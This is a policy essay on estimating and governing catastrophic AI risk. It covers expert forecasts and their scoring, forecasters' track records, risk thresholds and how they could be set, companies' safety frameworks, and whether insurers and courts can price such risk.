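Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, since people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but it does not show how large the bias is. Experts may also underestimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor set that possibility aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

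Another of their arguments for upward bias is weaker. They note that common scoring rules encourage an uncertain forecaster to choose the higher end of a range. If a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the best forecast under these rules is the average, 0.505%. This looks high beside 0.01%, but it is also the correct number for calculating expected harm, so the rules have not introduced an error.

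### Why a quiet year barely tests a forecast

Two common scoring rules show why skill at predicting catastrophes is so hard to test. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better.

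Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe this year and another gives 0.1%:

| Forecast | Brier score if no catastrophe | Brier score if catastrophe | Log score if no catastrophe | Log score if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

If no catastrophe occurs, the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001, although one thought the risk was ten times as high. On an ordinary question where the event happens, the scores for forecasts of 60% and 50% differ by 0.09, about 900 times as much. Scores on a few ordinary questions can therefore outweigh any difference on the catastrophe question. If both forecasters repeated their estimates every year, the evidence would favor the lower estimate by ten to one only after about 254 years without a catastrophe.

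Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

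Those totals are large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them separately. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Given enough time and questions, researchers could therefore test forecasters' skill at predicting rare events such as factory explosions or dam failures. But they could not assemble 1,000 independent cases of possible human extinction, and people who are good at predicting dam failures may not be good at predicting AI disasters.

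### How forecasters have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

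By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Combining forecasts improved accuracy, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and that rule does well on such questions until a disaster occurs.

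These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. They had advised anyone using the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because trained forecasters had outperformed specialists in earlier research. But the superforecasters did worse than the specialists on AI progress. The results do support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records, since the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

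The underestimates of AI continued. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd, a writer on AI, had taken part in the institute's newer panel, so the review covers some of his own predictions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
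| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026 |
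| Large effects on employment and economic output by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the most famous mathematical problems by the end of 2027.

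These tests are less independent than they appear, because anyone who expected AI progress to return to its earlier rate after it sped up in 2024 would have been wrong about several benchmarks at once. The last row also matters for catastrophic risk, because models became much more capable than expected without the large economic effects one might have predicted from their scores. An expert who underestimated AI's abilities may therefore have underestimated the risk of an attack, but could also have underestimated how well society would adapt.

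Capabilities are easier to forecast than catastrophes because forecasters can extend a past trend. Todd's forecasts improved after late 2025, once he saw that the faster trend was continuing and corrected how he interpreted benchmark scores. Someone forecasting a first AI catastrophe gets no such feedback until it happens.

### What officials have done with the numbers

Public officials have cited p(doom) estimates, sometimes in ways that suggest the numbers mean little to them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor considered that about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They complain that experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and that policymakers take only the vague fears from those numbers.

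After Hubinger's estimate in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet and discuss the danger. An estimate this uncertain may be reason enough to hold a meeting. Setting a legal limit or comparing the costs and benefits of a rule would require much more confidence in the figure, but neither Khan nor Sanders was using a forecast for those purposes.

### When a rough range is enough

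Defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is acting as though the risk is too low to justify restrictions, even if nobody writes down a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about an unprecedented event when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They advise governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but such policies might be far too weak if the risk were high.

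*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues for numerical forecasts, because they let the public see who has been right about AI progress and can be used alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful, provided the questions are clear.

The institute has put many questions of this kind to its newer panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so considerable uncertainty would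 remain even if they all agreed.

Policymakers can also ask for something other than a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but recommends other tools for expressing uncertainty. One simple approach is to work backward from the decision and ask how high the probability would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost:

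break-even probability = cost / (share of risk removed × harm)

Suppose a government would spend up to $10 million to prevent one death, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would count as a loss of $1 trillion. If a safeguard would halve the risk, its break-even probability depends on its cost:

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Break-even yearly probability | Worth it at 0.3%? | Worth it at 1.5%? |
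|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| $2 billion | 0.4% | No | Yes |
| $20 billion | 4% | No | No |

The specialists' two estimates differ fivefold, but the difference affects only the decision about the $2 billion safeguard. A government could adopt the cheapest safeguard and reject the most expensive without deciding which estimate was right. A wider range of estimates would leave more decisions unsettled. Someone who thought the yearly risk was one in a million would reject even the $50 million safeguard.

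This approach is much less useful for human extinction. If the harm includes the loss of everyone who might otherwise have been born, it is so large that even a tiny probability could justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

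## How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide?

The break-even calculation in the last section assumed that a government would pay up to $10 million to prevent one death. Somebody has to choose that figure, and somebody has to decide how much risk may remain once the worthwhile safeguards are in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies reduced them. Under the promise, they could state these thresholds as model capabilities instead of probabilities of harm, and most of the policies they later published did so.

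### Two uses for a risk threshold

That year Koessler and colleagues at GovAI argued in detail for risk thresholds. One of their examples is a rule limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

A company can use such a limit directly by estimating the risk before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and comparing the estimate with the limit. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates it again. Most industries with risk thresholds use them this way. Crossing the limit might block a release automatically, or it might only require the company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the decision.

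In the indirect use, analysts work out before a new model arrives which capabilities would push the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the capability threshold, so the company then only has to test what the model can do. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to judge whether existing plants need a new requirement.

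Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a risk threshold first, deriving capability thresholds from it, and basing decisions mainly on those. Direct estimates of risk would be a second check, in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date. Until the estimates improve, they should inform decisions but not determine them. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggested was too loose, if it distrusted the estimates or thought the capability very beneficial. This is reasonable advice for an honest company, but a careless one could easily use it to excuse a threshold that is too loose.

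### From a yearly risk to a capability limit

Suppose a regulator will tolerate an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that a model leads to a biological attack killing 1,000 people or more. Analysts believe that ten groups a year would try, and that a model would help them only with planning. Of the groups with a workable plan, 1% would get through the laboratory work, and 10% of those would cause that many deaths. (All these inputs are invented.) If the model raises the share of groups that produce a workable plan by an amount d, then:

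added risk = 10 × d × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 × d

To keep the added risk at or below 1 in 10,000, d can be at most 0.01, or one percentage point. If 5% of groups could produce a workable plan without the model, the capability limit would be 6%. Safeguards that kept nine of the ten groups from using the model would allow a rise of ten points, to 15%.

The answer depends heavily on the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treated a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office drew its upper line at 1 in a billion. The table applies each figure to the invented attack:

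| Tolerated added risk per year | Highest planning success, no safeguards | Highest planning success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 15% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5.01% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5.00001% | 5.0001% |

A company could check few of these limits. A controlled trial would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, it would need about 8,000 per group, and for a rise from 5% to 5.1%, about 750,000. Under the Swiss figure, the regulator would in effect ban any model that gave attackers measurable help.

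The limit also depends on every guess in the risk model. If 10% of groups with a plan, rather than 1%, could manage the laboratory work, the permitted rise would be a tenth as large. Deriving a capability threshold therefore still requires unreliable estimates, but analysts can make them once, before anyone knows whether a particular product will pass.

### Arguments for and against

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are defined in terms of harm to society. A limit on compute or capability can burden a harmless model, which a risk threshold would not do if the risk were estimated correctly. Risk thresholds can also put different dangers in the same units. A company that set its biology and cyber thresholds separately might unknowingly tolerate a thousand times as much risk from one as from the other. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates alone would reveal such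 a mismatch, but a threshold obliges the company to act on what it finds.

Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company with a finished model ready to sell to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria in the first stage of standard risk management, before any analysis. Finally, a risk threshold leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards instead of tying them to today's methods, but officials need enough expertise to check each company's estimates.

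Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating AI risk as the most serious objection to risk thresholds. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already limits responsibility for distant consequences, and that regulators could do the same for AI. A threshold might cover only single events that cause large-scale harm and involve no other developer who could be held accountable. This would make risk easier to estimate but leave out harm that builds up slowly.

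People will also disagree about what level of risk is acceptable, but companies already choose a level whenever they release a model, usually without stating it. The remaining objection, that a threshold rewards low estimates, matters most to the question of who should decide.

### Choices that no measurement settles

Regulators have usually set the acceptable level of risk by copying other industries, weighing costs and benefits, or looking at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. Copying is the most common method. Many regulators limit each person's yearly risk of death to 1 in a million. For 10,000 people living near a reactor, that limit allows one expected death a century. If everyone on Earth were exposed to an AI system, the same limit would allow about 8,000 expected deaths a year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would also just meet the limit,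 because each person's risk of death would be 1 in a million.

Greater benefits can justify a looser limit on risk, but someone has to compare them with the harms. Maritime regulators used aviation as a benchmark, estimated its benefits from company revenues, and calculated the benefit required for each expected death. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as advances in basic science. Revenue also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Airline passengers choose to fly, but the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic might never have used the AI model.

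**The cost of safeguards.** A regulator can allow more risk when safeguards are expensive, or it can follow Britain's nuclear regulator and consider cost only once the risk is below a fixed upper limit. Critics call the British "reasonably practicable" standard vague and say it can stifle innovation.

Suppose the limit on a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. A developer's best estimate is 1 in 20,000, but the true figure could plausibly be 1 in 2,000. The model meets the limit only if the regulator relies on the best estimate. Using the more cautious figure would let fewer dangerous models through but block more harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues favor a wider margin of safety for harms that are larger or harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear rules lower the limit itself with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a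 hundred times as rare.

A risk limit depends on whose lives and losses count, and over what period. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. For AI, someone would have to decide how much weight to give future generations, and whether to count workers who lose their jobs as well as people who die. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would not cover a weapons project that took three years. Because anyone in the world could be a victim, a government that sets a limit for its own companies also accepts risk for people abroad, who cannot vote it out.

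Regulators must also decide how to divide the limit among sources of risk. American launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. The FAA replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. If an AI regulator let each of ten companies add a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk, the public would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. Companies could make this worse by counting only the risk they add beyond that of the systems they expect competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

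### Later proposals

In February 2025 Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed principles for setting thresholds for "intolerable" risks. The risks fall into eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to deception, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The researchers recommend leaving a margin of safety, comparing each model with a suitable base case to judge whether it adds minimal or substantial risk, and involving many groups in the decision. They argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, before a disaster provides better data.

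The proposal applies to catastrophes and also to gradual harms that a limit on deaths from a single event would miss. But Raman and colleagues chose not to draw explicit red lines, so a regulator would still have to choose the numbers. Their definition of intolerable risk includes an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and people who disagree about politics will disagree about which changes are unwelcome.

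A plan from April 2026 is much more exact but covers less. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to fix two things before any testing: the highest acceptable failure rate, and the range of conditions in which it applies. A statistical test then decides whether the system passes. Their example is a car's automatic braking system, for which they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide that total among sources of error, weighting each by how often the car meets it. With invented figures, in failures per billion hours:

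| Condition | Share of driving time | Failure rate in that condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.8 |

This car would pass, since 0.8 is below 1. To estimate each rate, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of an image and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The tester then repeats this for many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

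Levy and Perl have not yet certified a real system, and their formula suggests that the aviation limit is out of reach. Reducing the sampling margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would require about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. The method is more practical for limits such as one failure in a thousand, which would require about 2.3 million images.

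The method also covers only ordinary failures. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks and events unlike those in the test, and they list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. When they altered text instead of images, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. Such a certificate could help a regulator approve a braking system but could not rule out a chatbot helping a terrorist. Only the order of work carries over to catastrophes, with a public body stating the acceptable failure rate before engineers start measuring.

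*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system for catastrophic risks in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerances set in advance. The paper leaves the choice of tolerances to policymakers.

Some researchers argue that certain harms are so severe that no probability above zero is acceptable, and no estimate can establish that a probability is zero. They looked at five fields, including aviation, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed tests. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety program does not accept probability estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them.

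Touzet and colleagues concede that today's AI cannot meet such a standard. Engineers can list the accidents a reactor must survive, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, a rule demanding proof of zero risk would keep every frontier model off the market. The tests in older industries prove only that a design survives a chosen set of failures, not that it carries zero risk. AI regulators could copy this approach, for instance by requiring a company to show that it could still shut a model down if any one of its monitoring systems failed.

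### Do companies state a tolerance?

In December 2025 SaferAI published a detailed review of what companies had committed themselves to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On defining a risk tolerance, every company scored below 25%, and only three reached 10%:

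| Company | Score on risk tolerance | What its framework stated | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Outcomes to prevent for each danger, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | A probability |
| OpenAI | 16% | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A probability |
| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | A probability, and any tolerance for loss of control |

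None of the 12 companies combined a severity with a probability, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Koessler and colleagues had warned about this kind of moving baseline.

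The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also depend on SaferAI's own idea of good risk management, and SaferAI had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. But anyone can check the main finding by looking for a probability in the documents. Stelling and colleagues calculate that even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, and only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes tolerance.

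The scoring predates Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026. A later review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), used evidence up to June 3, 2026. Its seven reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C−, while five other companies got a D or lower. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached their limits. The index grades each framework as a whole, so it does not show whether the companies' statements of risk tolerance had improved.

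### Regulators, companies or the public

Companies have the best information about their models and can set a tolerance without waiting for a law. Koessler and colleagues encourage them to start experimenting. But a company collects the revenue from a release, while other people would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. A company that set a strict limit by itself might also lose customers to less careful rivals, and the weakened promises to pause suggest that this pressure is real. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues consider it more legitimate for regulators to decide.

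Many specialists seem to agree that companies should not set the limits alone. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. One measure was a set of red lines, drawn by a third party, that would immediately halt a model's development or release if crossed. Between 51% and 78% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that this would be effective, compared with 70% to 91% for incident reporting. The survey asked the experts to assume competent regulators and good execution, and only about 8% of them worked in industry, so it provides little evidence about whether a real agency would choose sensible limits.

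Regulators have no special knowledge of how much risk people ought to accept. Levy and Perl compare the decision to setting a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in exchange for faster travel, and want structured public deliberation before officials choose a figure. Members of the public cannot estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is, but they can say whether they would accept a given risk in return for faster medical research. It would probably be best for elected officials to set the acceptable level of risk after such deliberation, and for companies and outside experts to estimate whether a model stays within it.

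That would still leave companies with a reason to make their estimates low. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, a model's true risk is 3 in 10,000, and the estimate multiplies the probabilities of five stages. If the company shades each one down by just 20%, the total falls by two-thirds and the model passes:

3 in 10,000 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.98 in 10,000

A company could bring its total risk estimate under the limit by slightly lowering the estimate for each stage, and no single figure would look dishonest. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, so that none of them knows what answer would achieve this. They also propose using more outside assessors and having regulators check the results or make their own estimates. Separate assessors would help less if the company chose and paid them all, since each would still know whether the client wanted a higher or lower estimate.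 A regulator could instead pay the assessors from public funds, as in the environmental audits that Guha and colleagues cited.

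## Can insurers and courts put a price on the risk?

Assessors paid by a developer have a reason to underestimate its risks. An insurer that underestimated them would pay more in claims than it expected, and one that overestimated them would lose customers. Courts also turn risk into money when they decide, after an accident, whether a company should have spent more on safety. Insurance and lawsuits might therefore put a price on catastrophic AI risk even though nobody has measured it directly.

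### How insurers set a premium

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects to pay, a margin in case that estimate is too low, the cost of holding capital in reserve for an unusually bad year, and the insurer's expenses and profit. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all reasonably foreseeable risks in 199 years out of 200 (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

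Because of this capital, two sets of policies with the same expected loss can have very different premiums. Imagine an insurer that sells 1,000 companies $1 million of cover each against a serious AI failure, and each company has a 1% chance of such a failure in any year. If the failures are unrelated, about ten companies will claim in a typical year, and 19 in the worst year of 200. But if all the companies depend on one AI model, and a fault in it would hit them together, the insurer will usually receive no claims and has a 1% chance of receiving 1,000. It must then keep almost the full $1 billion in reserve. Investors who supply the capital expect a return, here 8% a year:

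| | Unrelated failures | One fault hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Margin for uncertainty (assumed) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of capital beyond expected claims | $0.7 million | $79.2 million |
| Premium before expenses and profit | $15.7 million | $94.2 million |
| Premium as a share of the cover | 1.6% | 9.4% |

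The premium is six times as high in the second case. Anyone who inferred the probability of a failure from that premium would get 9.4%, although the insurer's estimate is 1%.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for insuring AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. The formula multiplies the severity of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance of many claims at once, and adds a profit margin. Because claims records are scarce and soon out of date, Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the probability from tests of how often a system fails in normal use, and the worst likely severity from attempts to break it. This could work for a customer-service chatbot that invents refund policies,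 because testers can watch it fail many times, but it would not give the probability of an epidemic.

### Conditions for insurance

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use six conditions for an insurable risk, condensed from a list that Berliner published in 1982. Catastrophic AI risk fails at least three of them:

| Condition | Does catastrophic AI risk meet it? |
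|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Partly: accidents do, but terrorists and hackers choose when to attack |
| Insurers can assess probability and severity | No: they have no past AI catastrophes to study |
| Losses are independent | No: three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | No: a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars |
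| Customers can afford the premium | Doubtful: insurers might ask for more than 10% of the cover each year |
| Insurance does not encourage harm or carelessness | Partly: an insured developer has less reason to take care, and criminals may prefer victims whose insurers will pay a ransom |

Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few models as the clearest new problem for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made a similar point to the Financial Times, saying that insurers could absorb one customer's very large AI loss but could not readily price a model provider's mistake that hit many customers at once.

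A developer could make some of these risks easier to insure, for example by limiting what its agents can do without human approval. But if the worst losses are large enough, selling more policies does not help the insurer. According to Trout and colleagues, each new policy then adds to the insurer's potential catastrophic losses faster than it adds premiums to pay for them.

### What insurers covered in 2026

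In June 2026 Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen products explicitly covered some AI losses. The insurer Munich Re concentrated on models whose performance declines, Armilla on false statements by AI systems, and Coalition on deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Another six were older kinds of policy, such as cyber insurance, that might cover AI losses without mentioning them. The remaining six were exclusions that removed AI coverage from existing policies or were expected to. The comparison relies on what insurers said publicly, so it does not show what they would pay on a claim.

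Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither grants nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026, so insurers had not charged for it. Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions. Dedicated AI policies offered up to $50 million of cover, far less than the largest companies will want.

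AI developers have also had trouble buying enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own money for a $1.5 billion settlement. A company that covers its own losses still has a reason to avoid them, but no insurer checks its estimate of the risk.

### Where private insurance runs out

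The limit is lower for one company than for the whole market. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a leading AI developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. The yearly premium would be about 6–10% of that amount, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects insurers would stop offering cover much above $500 million.

Trout and colleagues think that a catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars would strain the private insurance market but not overwhelm it. Above about $50 billion, they expect almost no private cover. These figures are informed judgments, not calculations. The report's contributors include people from insurers and AI companies, and its lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the market's growth.

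The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers $32.5 billion, a record at the time, and many insurers then withdrew or restricted terrorism cover. COVID-19 cost the United States roughly $20 trillion in today's money. Private insurers could therefore pay for a disaster that just met California's $1 billion threshold, but not for one as costly as COVID-19.

The United States handles the same problem in nuclear power by dividing coverage into layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with the leading developers insuring one another in the middle layer.

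Catastrophe bonds could provide some of the money. Investors earn interest on the bond but lose their money if the specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that each developer pay a base rate of interest plus a surcharge that depends on an independent index of its safety practices. Developers could then lower their surcharge by improving those practices. However, investors know much less than developers about the models, and somebody would still have to decide how much each safety practice lowers the risk.

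### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurers can also reduce a risk instead of just paying for it. In the 1970s, about 1 in 10,000 patients died under anesthesia. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists then pooled their claims and used them to find safer methods, and doctors who adopted these methods had their premiums cut by 15–25%. By the 1990s, the death rate was about 1 in 100,000. Trout and colleagues call this project a major reason for the improvement, but the project had thousands of past cases to learn from.

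Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers could do the same for AI, and base their case on cyber insurance. As Trout summarizes it, cyber insurers have struggled to tell how secure a customer's technology is, so they set prices mainly by things they can easily check, such as the customer's size and industry. Insurers can also cut their own costs without making anyone safer. After a breach, some hire lawyers who keep damaging findings secret, which reduces the customer's liability but stops others from learning what went wrong. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is also critical, arguing that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security.

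In a December 2025 reply, Trout accepts that insurers would find it very hard to price one developer's technology. But even a crude price can change how much of a risky activity a company does. Suppose an insurer charges every developer $1 million for each additional million users. A developer that expects to earn $800,000 from its next million users would stop expanding, even if the insurer knew nothing about its safeguards. Trout thinks this would help because competition pushes developers to release models faster and more widely than is good for society.

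The argument is sound, but such a price would not reward safety, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same number of users. Insurers could partly correct this by refusing to cover companies without certain safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. The price would also have to be roughly right. If the true expected harm were $50 million for each million users, a charge of $1 million would hardly slow developers down.

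Insurers have a mixed record of setting prices at the right level. In 2017, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims, despite the worldwide NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion in insured losses. But their policies exclude or limit coverage for many catastrophes, so this figure is little evidence of how well they price the largest ones.

Nuclear insurance provides better evidence for Trout's side. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of accident data found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also cover the cost of capital and a margin for uncertainty, and if the 1981 study did not remove these, it overstated how likely insurers thought an accident was. The result also may not carry over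 to AI, because insurers could inspect each reactor, and a reactor changes much less than an AI model.

Insurers did far worse with risks they had not thought about. Before September 2001, most American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterward, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers price risks competently once they know to look for them.

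Trout therefore wants governments to require the few leading AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and to forbid them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Insurers would probably not sell that much cover on the open market, so the developers would form a jointly owned insurer, or the government would make insurance companies form a pool. Either body would have one job and could hire the specialists it needed. A jointly owned insurer could also borrow engineers from the developers, but it would then depend on the companies whose risks it had to price.

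### Pricing imaginary disasters

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes a way to make insurers think about AI catastrophes before they happen. The proposal copies an exercise from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after insurers withdrew terrorism cover. The program requires insurers to offer this cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses from a very large attack.

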